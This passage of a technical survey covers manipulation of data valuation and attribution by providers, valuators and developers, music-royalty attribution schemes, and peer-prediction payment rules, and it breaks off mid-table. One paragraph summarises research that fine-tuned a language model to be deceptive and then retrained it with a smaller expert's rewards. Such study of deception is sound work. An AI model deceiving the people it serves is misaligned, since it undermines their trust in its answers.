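A provider with a single account and no duplicates can still alter its records. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) measured how much a provider can earn by making small changes when a developer buys data in rounds and keeps most of the old data from one round to the next. For each validation example, the developer pays equal amounts for the 100 highest-scoring training examples and nothing for the rest. In most of the image experiments, the first round had 10,000 images, and the second added 900 from honest providers and 100 from the manipulator.

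The manipulator could not see the training data, the validation data, the model's parameters or the scores. It could make only small changes to real examples and had to leave the labels alone. Wang and colleagues gave it one of two kinds of knowledge:

- In the shadow attack, the manipulator knows what kind of data the developer uses and how it trains. It trains stand-in models on similar data and adjusts its examples so that their gradients line up better with those of likely validation examples.
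- In the outlier attack, the manipulator can only submit inputs to the first-round model and see its predictions. It makes small changes that leave the model less confident in the correct label. Such an example has a long gradient, which many attribution methods reward.

The table shows the manipulator's share of the payments as a percentage of what it would have earned with unaltered data. The last column is for random noise of the same size.

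| Task and model | Attribution method | Shadow attack | Outlier attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | Influence functions | 456% | 644% | 99% |
| A smaller set of digits, small neural network | Data Shapley | 286% | 195% | not run |
| Handwritten digits, image network | TRAK | 417% | 596% | 104% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, larger image network | TRAK | 217% | 185% | 132% |
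| Shakespeare text, small language model | TRAK | not run | 263% | not run |

These large percentages are relative to a small base. The 100 images were about 1% of the training data and earned about 1% of the payments when unaltered. After the most successful attacks, they earned between 6% and 7%. Since the total payment is fixed, the extra money came from the other providers' payments.

The noise column supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the gains come from careful design, except on CIFAR-10. There, random noise alone raised the manipulator's share from 0.95% to 1.25%, and the outlier attack raised it to 1.76%. Any disturbance to the images may therefore produce more than a third of the attack's gain.

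Exact knowledge of the developer's methods mattered little. The shadow attack adjusted examples to raise a simple gradient dot product, but it also worked against influence functions, TRAK and Data Shapley. On CIFAR-10, the manipulator still earned 206% when the stand-in models had a smaller architecture than the developer's, compared with 217% when the architectures matched. Changes aimed at the first-round model also carry over to the retrained one. For influence functions, Wang and colleagues prove that changing one of n training examples shifts the scores by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a high score on the first-round model remains high after retraining.

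The result for Data Shapley shows that a method that compares trained models is also vulnerable to manipulation. Long gradients can't fully explain it, since the definition of the Shapley value doesn't involve gradients. But the result comes from one small experiment in which the manipulator supplied 30 images. The payment rule may also matter, because when only the top 100 examples are paid for, a small rise in score can turn no payment into a full one. Wang and colleagues did not try paying in proportion to scores.

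Later work has found related weaknesses. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) showed how to raise memorization scores, which measure how much a model's prediction for an example depends on having trained on it. This attack, too, needed only the model's outputs, and it worked on a range of image classification tasks. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) found that TRAK and LoGra scores shift towards data a language model has learned less well, which is similar to the weakness behind the outlier attack. According to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026), studies rarely consider participants who manipulate attribution scores while keeping their data useful.

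Wang and colleagues do not test a defence. Using gradient cosines would probably weaken the outlier attack but do less against the shadow attack, which also targets the gradients' direction. Linking similar submissions doesn't help when the altered records have no copies. Rejecting outliers could miss the altered images, which still look normal because the changes are small. It could also exclude honest providers, since Song and colleagues found that filters in gradient markets often turned away honest sellers with unusual data.

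## Can the model developer or the valuator shift the scores?

Like data providers, the valuator and the model developer can manipulate data values. The valuator chooses how to calculate them, the developer trains the model, and either may save or earn money by changing the result. This is now a practical question in music licensing, where collecting societies, which gather royalties for songwriters, have started to adopt payment based on measured influence.

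### Who proposes to pay by influence

In September 2025, the Swedish society STIM licensed Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets people generate music. Desmarais (2025) reported that it did so on behalf of 100,000 artists. Under STIM's *License for AI services*, an AI company must use an approved attribution provider to determine which works influenced an output and how much. Songfox uses Sureel. The first version of the scheme was small because STIM limited it to works whose owners it had asked individually.

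SOCAN (2026), the Canadian music rights society, is also exploring paying songwriters based on influence measurements from the company Musical AI. Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution (2026) promise independent musicians payments "tied to measurable contribution".

In June 2026, Warner Music Group agreed to buy Sureel, so a large owner of music will also own a company that measures how much music contributes to AI models. Warner says Sureel will remain a standalone platform for the whole industry. According to *華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤* (陳, 2026), a report in the Taiwanese trade press, Sureel had long called for attribution by independent third parties. The same report says some researchers doubt that anyone can determine one song's contribution when tens of millions of works go into training.

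Some schemes avoid measuring influence. GEMA's *Two components* describes the German society's licence, which charges AI companies 30% of the net income from a music generator, with a minimum royalty that depends on how much music the generator produces. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that companies selling access to AI models in the EU pay a percentage of that revenue into a single fund. Most of the money would go to creators through collecting societies, and a fixed share would go to libraries, museums, public broadcasters and similar bodies. In return, copyright owners could no longer opt out of training on publicly available content.

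### Choices that a utility function leaves open

A valuator may be able to favour someone without falsifying anything. A semivalue needs a score for every smaller coalition as well as for the full dataset. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that the buyer's task determines how to train a model on all the data but often doesn't determine the smaller coalitions' scores. They study three choices that leave the final model unchanged.

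One choice the analyst makes is how to value very small coalitions. Suppose an analyst fits an ordinary linear regression with 100 input variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records the regression has no unique solution, so the analyst has to decide what such a coalition is worth. The analyst might reasonably use a modified regression that works with little data, or treat the coalition as if it had no data. The OpenDataVal software ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the dataset or learning algorithm.

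The scale of the score also affects how credit is divided. Mean squared error and its square root always rank models in the same order, but they can split credit differently. If one dataset cuts the mean squared error from 9 to 4 and a second then cuts it from 4 to 1, the first gets 5 points and the second gets 3. On the square-root scale, the error falls from 3 to 2 to 1, so they get equal credit.

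The remaining choice is how to weigh different kinds of error. For a medical test, a valuator might use

net benefit = true positive rate − p / (1 − p) × false positive rate

where p reflects how costly a false alarm is. At p = 0.5, false alarms count as much as correct detections, and at p = 0.6 they count 1.5 times as much. Few hospitals could say which is right.

The three-hospital example shows how much this can matter. Each rule in the table uses the same seven trained models and gives scores that total 36 points.

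| Scoring rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above chance | 11.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Same, but one hospital's data alone counts as no data | 9.3 | 9.3 | 17.3 |
| Square of accuracy above chance, rescaled | 9.2 | 9.2 | 17.5 |
| Square root of accuracy above chance, rescaled | 11.8 | 11.8 | 12.4 |

A buyer could justify using the square by arguing that a classifier only becomes useful when it is fairly accurate, or the square root by arguing that the first improvements matter most. Hospital C's payment differs by about $5,000 between the two.

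Leave-one-out is less sensitive to these choices. It does not use small coalitions, and changing the scale changes its amounts but not its ranking, as long as the new scale preserves the order of the models. The Banzhaf value gives small coalitions little weight when there are many players, so it is less sensitive to how the valuator handles them, but this does not make it less sensitive to the other two choices.

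### How far the values move

Diehl and Wilson tested the three choices on five public datasets, including credit records and birth weights. They used logistic regression for three classification tasks and ridge regression, a linear method that works with little data, for two regression tasks. For small coalitions, they tried every cut-off up to 10% of the dataset and gave any coalition below the cut-off the score of an untrained model. For the scale, they compared mean squared error with its square root. For weighing errors, they tried 100 values of p between 0.5 and 0.6.

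They measured the gap between each example's highest and lowest Shapley payments, as a multiple of the average payment. On the credit data, changing only the small-coalition cut-off shifted the median example's payment by about 5 times the average, and some by up to 15 times. Most examples in the other datasets also shifted substantially. Payments to random groups containing 10% of the data shifted too, so gains and losses within a group did not fully cancel out, and a valuator could favour a whole group.

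These are worst cases for one example or group at a time. The total is fixed, so no rule could give everyone their best result at once. Some of the spread may also be sampling error, because Diehl and Wilson estimated the values from sampled coalitions and a range depends only on the highest and lowest estimates.

The choices affected data cleaning less. If a developer deleted the lowest-valued 10% of examples, between 2% and 5% of all examples would be kept under one rule and deleted under another, which is a large part of what the developer deletes. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) also found that rankings change with design choices, including rankings by the Banzhaf value, which Wang and Jia proposed for its stability.

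### How cheaply a valuator can find a favourable rule

Shapley values take a lot of computation, but Diehl and Wilson show that searching through thousands of utility functions adds little to the computation an honest valuation already needs. If there are only a few candidate rules, the valuator can run the calculation under each and keep the one that pays its friends most. All the rules in the hospital table use the same trained models, so the search requires no further training.

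Searching over error weights takes even less work. Because semivalues are additive, a group's total value equals its value for true positives minus p/(1 − p) times its value for false positives. The total is linear in p/(1 − p), so the best result for the group is always at one end of the allowed range. The valuator calculates the two values once and checks both ends.

With two options for each of 50 coalition sizes, there are about 10¹⁵ possible rules for small coalitions. But a group's total is a weighted sum of coalition scores, so the options for each size contribute separately. The valuator can pick the better option one size at a time, comparing 100 options in all.

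None of this leaves an obvious trace, since each choice looks like an ordinary technical decision. Diehl and Wilson also stress that even an honest valuator has no principled way to choose between rules that would result in very different payments.

### Training a model to give the desired scores

Whoever trains the model can also change the scores without changing the data or the formula. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, consider a trainer who colludes with a data seller. The trainer looks for parameters that are close to the honestly trained ones but give the seller's example a higher influence score than the other examples. They tested this on linear classifiers that used image features from a pretrained network.

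Yadav and colleagues picked 50 training images from each of three image datasets and tried to make each one the most influential in its dataset. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of the images while losing at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, and for 85% to 94% when they accepted losses of up to 5.7 points. Just training harder on the chosen image never made it the most influential. They also prove that some examples have scores that no choice of model can change.

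A simpler trick is to multiply all the model's weights by a constant, which changes the influence scores but not the classifier's predicted labels or accuracy. Yadav and colleagues used this to distort scores that a developer might use to make a model fairer, and a measure of the resulting model's fairness changed by up to 16%.

If a dishonest trainer makes up influence scores for a linear model, an auditor who can submit test cases may be able to detect it without seeing the training data. In a table of honest scores with one row per test case, the rank is no higher than the number of features, so beyond a certain number of rows, every row is a combination of earlier ones. The auditor can check whether the reported scores fit this pattern. The check doesn't work if the trainer changes the model instead, because the scores are then correct for a model chosen to produce them.

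### Ordinary further training

The attack by Yadav and colleagues requires an attacker who fully knows the influence formula, and it has been shown only for small linear models. Keating and colleagues study a developer who doesn't know how the valuator measures influence, never sees a score and follows all the rules. Their valuator is an independent third party with genuine copies of the data and the exact model that produced the output.

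The attack relies on well-learned examples having short gradients. In the heart disease classifier, the length of a patient's gradient is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the true diagnosis. Suppose two patients with heart disease both have a predicted probability of 0.7, so both gaps are 0.3. Further training on the first patient raises that probability to 0.9, and training in the opposite direction on the second lowers it to 0.3. The gaps are now 0.1 and 0.7, so if the two patients' feature vectors are equally long, the second patient's gradient is seven times as long as the first's. Language models behave similarly when they predict the next piece of text, and both TRAK and LoGra compare gradients.

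A developer can reduce authors' pay by training the model more on their books, a common step called fine-tuning. It can reduce their pay further by making the model unlearn text the developer doesn't pay for, which means training it to predict that text badly.

Keating and colleagues trained NanoGPT, a language model with about 11 million parameters that predicts one character at a time, on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They treated 5 books as free to the developer and 15 as belonging to authors who must be paid, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books. The model then wrote continuations of 200 passages. At 1,000 points in these continuations, the valuator ranked all the training examples and paid the top 1,000 equally, a rule taken from an earlier royalty proposal for music generators. Before any manipulation, authors received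 72% of the money, close to their 75% share of the books.

| Further training | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra | Next-character accuracy on authors' books | Output matched to the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 0.681 | 0.674 |
| Fine-tuning on authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 0.605 | 0.824 |
| Fine-tuning and weak unlearning of free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 0.580 | 0.792 |
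| Fine-tuning and stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 0.484 | 0.821 |

The strongest unlearning cut the worst-affected author's share under TRAK from 13 cents to 1 cent. A developer can also target one author. In a model trained on only the first *Star Wars* screenplay and *Romeo and Juliet*, targeting George Lucas cut his share for a *Star Wars*-like passage from 45 cents to 10 cents.

Keating and colleagues argue that the developer gets more out of the authors' books while paying less for them. The evidence that the developer gets more is mixed. When asked which of the 20 books each continuation sounded like, GPT-4o chose the right one more often after every attack. But accuracy on unseen passages from the authors' books fell each time, and the attack that cut the TRAK share to 26 cents lowered it by nearly 20 percentage points, which few developers would accept. Fine-tuning alone reduced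 accuracy less, but it cut authors' pay by only 7% to 9%.

The result also may not apply to large models or to the companies now measuring influence in music. Warner says Sureel breaks each work into parts and traces how AI models use them, but that description doesn't show whether its scores depend on gradient length.

### What would make the scores harder to shift

The buyer and the providers could agree on the utility function before anyone submits data, so that the valuator can't try out rules on the actual submissions. But someone who knows roughly what each provider holds could still predict whom a rule will favour. Hospital C's data is weak alone but useful in combination, so C would benefit from any rule that ignores small coalitions. Diehl and Wilson suggest that the parties choose the rule together, that valuators record how they chose it, or that regulators limit the options in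 a given field. They doubt that transparency is enough if the valuator can still choose freely.

An auditor can run the same search for a favourable rule and report the lowest and highest payment that each provider would receive under any rule the parties consider reasonable. In the hospital table, C earns between 12.4 and 17.5 points and comes first under all four rules, so a buyer could rely on the ranking but would have to negotiate the amounts.

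Neither remedy stops a developer from changing the model. Keating and colleagues do not test a defence or claim that all payment by attribution must fail. Correcting for gradient length might weaken their attack, but a developer could still change the gradients' directions.

Another option is to set the total payment separately from how it is divided. In Keating and colleagues' experiment, the developer saves money because each dollar is split between its free books and the authors' books. If it owed a fixed share of its income to outside authors alone, lowering all their scores would save it nothing. GEMA's licence and Open Future's fund both set the total this way, and a collecting society could still use influence scores to divide the money. The developer would then care about the scores only if it owned some of the works or had a deal with someone who did. The drawback is that a developer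 would owe the same percentage however much its model relied on the authors' work. It would also have a reason to understate its income, although GEMA's minimum royalty limits how much it could save.

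## How can providers be paid so that honesty is their best choice?

Fixing the total that a developer owes doesn't stop providers from inventing or editing data. Peer prediction, a family of payment rules designed for this problem, pays each provider according to how well its data predicts the other providers' data. The developer therefore doesn't need a validation set, which a provider could learn about.

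The idea comes from surveys, product reviews and peer grading, where nobody can check whether an answer is honest. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) credits Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) with the first rule under which honesty is strictly best if everyone else is honest. That rule required the designer to know in advance how people's answers would be related. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng) adapts a later version, which requires less prior knowledge, to whole datasets.

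### Predicting the other providers' data

Suppose that every hospital's records depend on the same unknown quantity θ, such as the share of people with a disease or the parameters of a regression. The buyer starts with a prior p(θ), which gives the probability of each value before anyone submits data. A dataset D changes these probabilities to p(θ|D). The pointwise mutual information of two datasets is

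PMI(D₁, D₂) = Σ p(θ|D₁) × p(θ|D₂) / p(θ)

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. It equals p(D₂|D₁) / p(D₂), which is how many times more likely the second dataset becomes once we know the first. If θ is the only link between the datasets, then p(D₂|D₁) is the sum of p(D₂|θ) × p(θ|D₁). By Bayes' rule, p(D₂|θ) is p(θ|D₂) × p(D₂) / p(θ), and substituting this gives the formula. A result of 1 means that neither dataset helps to predict the other.

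The buyer pays each provider the logarithm of this number, with D₁ as the provider's dataset and D₂ as everyone else's. *Water from Two Rocks* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) introduced the payment for forecasts. The buyer only has to know how to update its beliefs about θ. In a regression of blood pressure on age, for example, it needs to know how blood pressure varies with age, but not how old each hospital's patients tend to be.

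The logarithm of the ratio is log p(D₂|D₁) − log p(D₂), where D₁ is the provider's data and D₂ is the others' data. If the others' data is fixed, the provider can't influence the second term. The first term is a log score for predicting the others' data. The log score is proper, so a provider maximises its expected pay by submitting the data that leads to its real prediction.

Averaged over all the datasets that could occur, an honest provider's pay equals the mutual information between its data and the others' data. Mutual information is never negative, so an honest provider doesn't lose money on average. Deleting, relabelling or copying records can't increase the mutual information, because none of these operations adds information about what the others hold. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality.

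### A coin with two possible biases

A coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and the two are equally likely. Alice and Bob each see a different flip and report it to a buyer who wants to know which coin it is. After one heads, the probability that it is the 80% coin is 0.8. If both report heads, the pointwise mutual information is (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.36, and each earns log 1.36 = 0.307. If their reports differ, the pointwise mutual information is 0.64 and each earns log 0.64 = −0.446.

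Suppose Alice saw heads and Bob is honest. Bob also saw heads with probability 0.68.

| Alice's report | Prediction that Bob saw heads | Pay if Bob saw heads | Pay if Bob saw tails | Alice's average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.68 | 0.307 | −0.446 | 0.066 |
| Heads, twice | 0.76 | 0.425 | −0.754 | 0.048 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | 0.32 | −0.446 | 0.307 | −0.205 |

Reporting the flip twice lowers Alice's pay because it makes the prediction overconfident. If she had seen two real flips and reported both, she would earn 0.100 on average, which is more than she earns for reporting one. Under the Shapley value, by contrast, copying data often raises a provider's pay.

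The payment depends on more than mutual information. If Alice always reported the opposite of what she saw, her reports would contain just as much information about Bob's flip, but she would earn −0.205 because the buyer calculates her payment as if "tails" meant she saw tails. A buyer without a model of the coin couldn't penalize her this way. It would see that Alice and Bob agree 32% of the time, which could equally come from two honest people looking at coins with opposite biases. Zheng and colleagues note that many peer prediction rules aren't strictly truthful for this reason.

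Chen, Shen and Zheng call a payment sensitive if a provider expects to lose money whenever its report would lead the buyer to different beliefs about θ than its true data would. Sim and colleagues have a similar requirement. If each provider's data leads to the right beliefs on its own, so does the pooled data. If each of θ's m possible values produces a different pattern of data, the payment is sensitive as long as the other providers have at least m − 1 records between them. Bob's one flip is therefore enough in the coin example.

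The paper makes a weaker claim about estimating the average of a normal distribution with a known variance, where it says the payment detects copying and withholding but not necessarily other changes. This seems too pessimistic, because changing the reported average also changes the prediction. Suppose the prior for the average is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and readings have variance 1. A provider with a reading of 1 implicitly predicts 0.5 for someone else's reading. Reporting 2 instead moves the prediction to 1 and lowers the provider's average payment by 0.083.

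### Making the payments affordable

Logarithms can be negative, and some have no lower limit. To use the rule with a fixed budget, the buyer finds the lowest possible score L and the highest possible score R, and pays a provider with score s

(budget / number of providers) × (s − L) / (R − L)

If the buyer has $200 and accepts one flip from each person, this amounts to paying Alice and Bob $100 each if their reports match and nothing if they differ. After seeing heads, Alice expects $68 for reporting heads and $32 for reporting tails.

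Someone who reports heads without ever seeing the coin can expect $50. Chen, Shen and Zheng point out that making every payment non-negative lets people with no real data make money, especially if they can open several accounts. The rule also pays Alice only $18 more for looking at the coin than for guessing. If looking costs her more than that, honest data collection isn't worth it.

They also do not guarantee that data leading to more accurate conclusions always earns more. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) makes this an explicit requirement in a setting with more than two providers, where honesty must be an equilibrium and submitting more real data must strictly increase a provider's expected reward.

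### When everyone tells the same lie

If Alice and Bob both always report heads, each earns 0.307, more than four times the 0.066 they average by reporting honestly. This is also an equilibrium, since Alice would lose money by reporting tails while Bob keeps reporting heads. Under this rule, honesty is an equilibrium but not the best-paid one.

Chen, Shen and Zheng have a second rule for buyers who collect the same kind of data repeatedly, which happens to remove this problem. Suppose the buyer brings a new coin each day, whose bias has nothing to do with the previous coin's. It waits a day before paying, then compares each report with the others' reports from the same day and from the next day:

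score = f′(1 / PMI with next day's reports) − f\*(f′(1 / PMI with same day's reports))

Several choices of f work. The paper suggests f(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), for which f′(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and f\*(y) = y ln y + (1 − y) ln(1 − y). The score then stays within fixed limits whatever the data looks like, so the buyer no longer has to work out L and R for each model. (*Water from Two Rocks* gave an earlier version of this score with the ratio upside down, which Chen, Shen and Zheng corrected.)

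For the coin, the scores are:

| | Alice matches Bob on the same day | Alice differs from Bob on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's report matches Bob's next report | 1.306 | 1.137 |
| Alice's report differs from Bob's next report | 1.457 | 1.288 |

A provider's score rises when its report matches the other provider's report from the same day, and falls when it matches the other's report from the next day. If both are honest, they match 68% of the time on the same day and half the time across days, and each earns an average of 1.327. If both always report heads, they always match and each earns 1.306, so this lie no longer earns more than honesty. But if they agree to report heads on even days and tails on odd days, they always match on the same day and never across days, and each earns 1.457, more than honesty does.

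A more general approach has the same gap. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes paying each person the mutual information between their answers and a peer's, partly to stop people agreeing on identical answers. Constant answers have no mutual information, so always saying heads would earn nothing. But if Alice and Bob agree to alternate, their answers have mutual information of ln 2 = 0.693, ten times the honest amount, because both follow the calendar instead of the coin.

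According to Zheng and colleagues, research on payment rules that compare many tasks always assumes that a person's report on one task depends only on what they observed for that task, and often assumes that people treat every task the same way. The usual justification is that the designer can shuffle the tasks so that people can't tell them apart. That could work for grading anonymous essays, but two hospitals submitting records each month would know which month it is.

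Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a version with separate predictors, called experts. An expert predicts Bob's answer before and after seeing Alice's. Alice earns the increase in the logarithm of the probability the expert gives to Bob's actual answer, and the expert earns more for more accurate predictions. If Alice and Bob always say heads, a competent expert is certain of heads both times and Alice earns nothing. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when everyone shares the same prior, no other equilibrium pays anyone more on average than the honest one.

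This theorem also assumes that an answer depends only on the person's own information. If Alice and Bob alternated secretly, an expert who didn't know the pattern would go from 50% to certainty, and Alice would again earn 0.693. The paper applies the method to language models' answers rather than to datasets. A model with 8 billion parameters was fine-tuned to be deceptive, then trained on rewards from an expert model with only 135 million parameters, which restored most of the lost truthfulness.

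The simplest protection for a data buyer is some data of its own. If the buyer compared Alice's report with a flip it had seen itself, she would lose 0.069 on average by always saying heads, whatever she had agreed with Bob.

### What can go wrong without a conspiracy

Even without collusion, a provider can earn more by being dishonest if the buyer doesn't verify identities. Copying a record into a second account can be very profitable, although copying it within one submission loses money. In the coin example, suppose Alice registers twice and reports her one flip from both accounts, while Bob is honest. The buyer scores each of her accounts against Bob's report and the other account's. If Alice and Bob saw the same side, each of her accounts earns 0.425, and otherwise each earns 0. Her two accounts together earn 0.578 on average instead of 0.066, and Bob's average falls to 0.048.

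The provider and the buyer must also share a prior and a model. Suppose Alice has good reason to think the coin is 90% likely to favour heads, but the buyer's formula uses 50%. If she then sees tails, she still thinks Bob saw heads with probability 0.62. She expects to lose 0.156 by reporting tails and to gain 0.018 by reporting heads, so she lies. A provider who knows more than the buyer may therefore have a reason to hide an unusual result.

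Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of a shared prior unrealistic and the main barrier to using peer prediction. They prove that honesty is still approximately the best choice if there are many participants and many experts whose different priors come from the same population. This is because a lie tailored to one expert's views then has little effect on the average. The required numbers grow as the participants' beliefs differ more, so the result may not help much in a market with five hospitals.

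The formula also assumes that the datasets are independent once we know θ. For a linear regression, this means that providers draw their patients independently and the random errors are independent. Two hospitals that submit the same patients break this assumption. If Alice and Bob had seen the same flip, their honest reports would always match, and the buyer would pay each of them 0.307 for one piece of information.

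A shared fault could also mean that the only hospital with good data is paid less for reporting it honestly. If every other hospital's blood pressure monitors read ten points too high, a hospital with accurate monitors would predict the others' data better by adding ten points to its own readings. Chen, Shen and Zheng recommend expanding θ to cover such common causes, or removing the parts of the data that create extra correlations. Both require the buyer to know about the common cause.

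### Scoring data by its information about a test set

Buyers with a test set can use the same formula with the test data T in place of the other providers' data. Chen, Qi and colleagues use it to judge data curation (choosing, deleting or adding training examples). Under their standard, which comes from Blackwell's work on information, one dataset is less informative about θ than another if someone could produce the first from the second without any further information about θ.

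Chen, Qi and colleagues call a curation method strategic if its result is less informative in this sense, even if it raises test scores. Adding synthetic examples from a model trained on the same dataset is strategic, and so is choosing which examples to keep without using outside information. The definition is broad enough to cover a seller who removes exact duplicates, which many buyers would consider helpful.

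They prove that a strategic method can never raise the expected mutual information with the test data. Measuring the information about θ directly would be a mistake, because the buyer doesn't know the true θ and would rely on the data to decide how certain to be. In the coin example, reporting one heads moves the buyer's beliefs by 0.193 on the same logarithmic scale, and reporting it twice moves them by 0.469, so a buyer who paid for that movement would reward copying.

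The remaining difficulty is computation. A classifier may have hundreds or thousands of parameters, which makes it impractical to sum over every value of θ. Chen, Qi and colleagues avoid the sum with the formula

log [ p(η|D) × p(η|T) / ( p(η) × p(η|D, T) ) ]

where η is any one value of θ. The buyer trains a Bayesian model on D, another on T and a third on both together, then reads off the probability that each gives to η. With one heads in D and one in T, choosing η as the 80% coin gives 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.941) = 1.36. Choosing the 20% coin gives 0.2 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.059), which is also 1.36.

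To test the estimates, they built pairs of image datasets with a known amount of mutual information by controlling how the label mix in one related to the label mix in the other. With 100 images per dataset, the rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.97 to 0.98 on three image collections. The best of the other methods they tried reached 0.63 to 0.77.

They then applied the score to the deletions that raised test accuracy in all three of their image tasks. The table shows the change in the score, with reported standard deviations of about 2 or less.

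| Task | After removing wrong labels | After deleting images to match the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 or 1 | +13.59 | −13.96 |
| Aeroplane or car | +1.53 | −4.68 |
| Cat or dog | +20.95 | −2.75 |

Only removing errors raised the score. The most repetitive set of language-model training examples scored 25.8, compared with 40.5 for a random set and 41.0 for the most varied one. The models' accuracies on the Reddit preferences followed the same order but were nearly identical.

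The score is better for ranking datasets than for setting prices. When Chen, Qi and colleagues increased the prior variance tenfold in the aeroplane and car task, the gain from removing errors fell from 2.12 to 1.58, and the loss from matching the test set grew from 6.17 to 8.36. The signs stayed the same, but a payment based on these amounts would have changed by a quarter or more. They also found that the method can fail if the datasets are too small to train a useful model, or so large that the samples drawn for repeated estimates overlap. All their tests of the score used logistic regression as the Bayesian model.

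As with any log score, the guarantee fails if the test set has leaked. If Alice knew that the buyer's own flip was heads, she could report heads a hundred times and earn 0.47 instead of 0.307.

### Comparing vendors with the pool

Sellers in data markets often show buyers only a small sample, and buyers must use it to decide whose full dataset to buy. *Data Distribution Valuation* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rates each seller by how closely its sample resembles a reference. It measures this with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar records are within each dataset with how similar they are across the two. The discrepancy is zero when the distributions are identical.

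Xu and colleagues assume that a fraction ε of each vendor's records comes from some other distribution and the rest from the one the buyer wants. If the buyer has clean reference data, a vendor's value is then −ε times the distance between the two distributions, so doubling the fraction of bad records doubles the loss. If the buyer has no clean data, they use an equal mixture of all the vendors' samples as the reference.

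In an experiment to test whether a vendor gains by misreporting, one of five vendors added random noise to its images. The most valuable vendor had clean handwritten digits, and the others mixed in growing shares of images from another collection of handwriting. A vendor that added noise lowered its own value. When any of the four vendors with mixed data misreported, the values based on the pool had a correlation of at least 0.999 with the values based on clean reference data. When the vendor with clean data misreported, the correlation was only 0.48, because the pool no longer contained a clean sample for comparison.

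Adding random noise is easy to discourage because it makes a vendor's data less like everyone else's. A vendor might instead make its data more like the pool. Suppose three vendors have 0%, 20% and 40% bad records, all from the same source. The pool then has 20% bad records, so the middle vendor matches it exactly and gets the highest possible value. The clean vendor could raise its value by adding bad records. Xu and colleagues claim only approximate truthfulness, which limits how much a vendor can gain by misreporting. The limit gets looser as the pool and the vendors' own data move further from the distribution the buyer wants.

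### Paying people to collect data

The rules above mostly assume that providers already have their data. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) designs a market in which contributors must pay to collect data and could invent readings instead. The buyers want to know the mean of a normal distribution with known variance σ². A broker knows what each contributor pays per reading and tells each one how many to collect.

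The cheapest contributor collects all the readings but one, and the second cheapest collects the last one as a check. The broker pays each of them a fixed amount minus a penalty:

penalty = c × N² / σ² × (difference between the two reported averages)²

Here c is the contributor's cost per reading and N is the number of readings the broker asked it for. Suppose the broker wants ten blood pressure readings, σ is 10 points, and the cheapest contributor can collect them for $1 each. The broker asks it for nine, so the penalty is 0.81 times the squared difference. The table shows what the contributor can expect if it collects a different number but submits nine readings with the same average as the ones it collected.

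| Readings collected | Cost | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $162 | $163 |
| 4 | $4 | $101.25 | $105.25 |
| 9 | $9 | $90 | $99 |
| 12 | $12 | $87.75 | $99.75 |

The broker sets the size of the penalty so that collecting exactly nine readings is cheapest. The fixed amount covers the $99 and adds a share of the market's profit. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy prove that if one contributor collects and reports as asked, the other does best by doing the same. If the second contributor pays $1.50 per reading, having it collect one reading as a check leaves the market only $0.50 worse off than if everyone were honest, and the paper proves that no market with honest reporting in equilibrium can do better.

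They also prove that no rule can make collecting data a contributor's best choice regardless of what the others do. If nobody else collects anything, a contributor can invent readings from any normal distribution, and the broker has nothing to compare them with. Fan and colleagues could guarantee honest cost reports regardless of what the other sellers did, but only because they assumed the data was genuine.

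Unlike peer prediction with the coin, this market needs no prior, because its guarantee is for the worst case over every possible average. This is also a limitation because real contributors usually have some idea of the answer. A contributor who invents nine readings around a guess that is off by e points spends nothing on collecting data and expects a penalty of 81 + 0.81e² dollars. That is less than $99 if the guess is within 4.7 points, which someone who knows typical blood pressures might manage.

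The payments also vary widely. In the example, the penalty has a standard deviation of about $127 for a contributor whose costs are $9, because the check is a single noisy reading. An honest contributor could owe the broker money. According to the paper, splitting the work evenly among contributors who share the lowest cost makes the payments less variable, and models with more parameters will probably need more checking data.

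The two contributors could also cheat together by agreeing on an invented average. With the cheapest such average, they would avoid both the penalty and the cost of collecting data, saving $99 on average.

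## Can a payment be both fair and truthful?

Peer prediction gives providers a reason to be honest, but its payments may not reflect how much data each one supplied. With two providers, it always pays both the same amount, because the pointwise mutual information of two datasets is the same in either order. If Alice reports two heads and Bob reports one, each earns 0.425, although Alice supplied twice as much data.

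Scoring each provider separately against a hidden test set avoids this problem but ignores the overlap between providers. Sim and colleagues give an example with three providers, the largest of which has 400 points from a synthetic regression problem. One of the smaller providers has 300 points that nobody else has, and the other has 250 points that the largest provider also has.

| Provider | Score of its data alone | Score with the largest provider's data | Shapley value |
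|---|---|---|---|
| 300 unique points | 0.131 | 0.165 | 0.049 |
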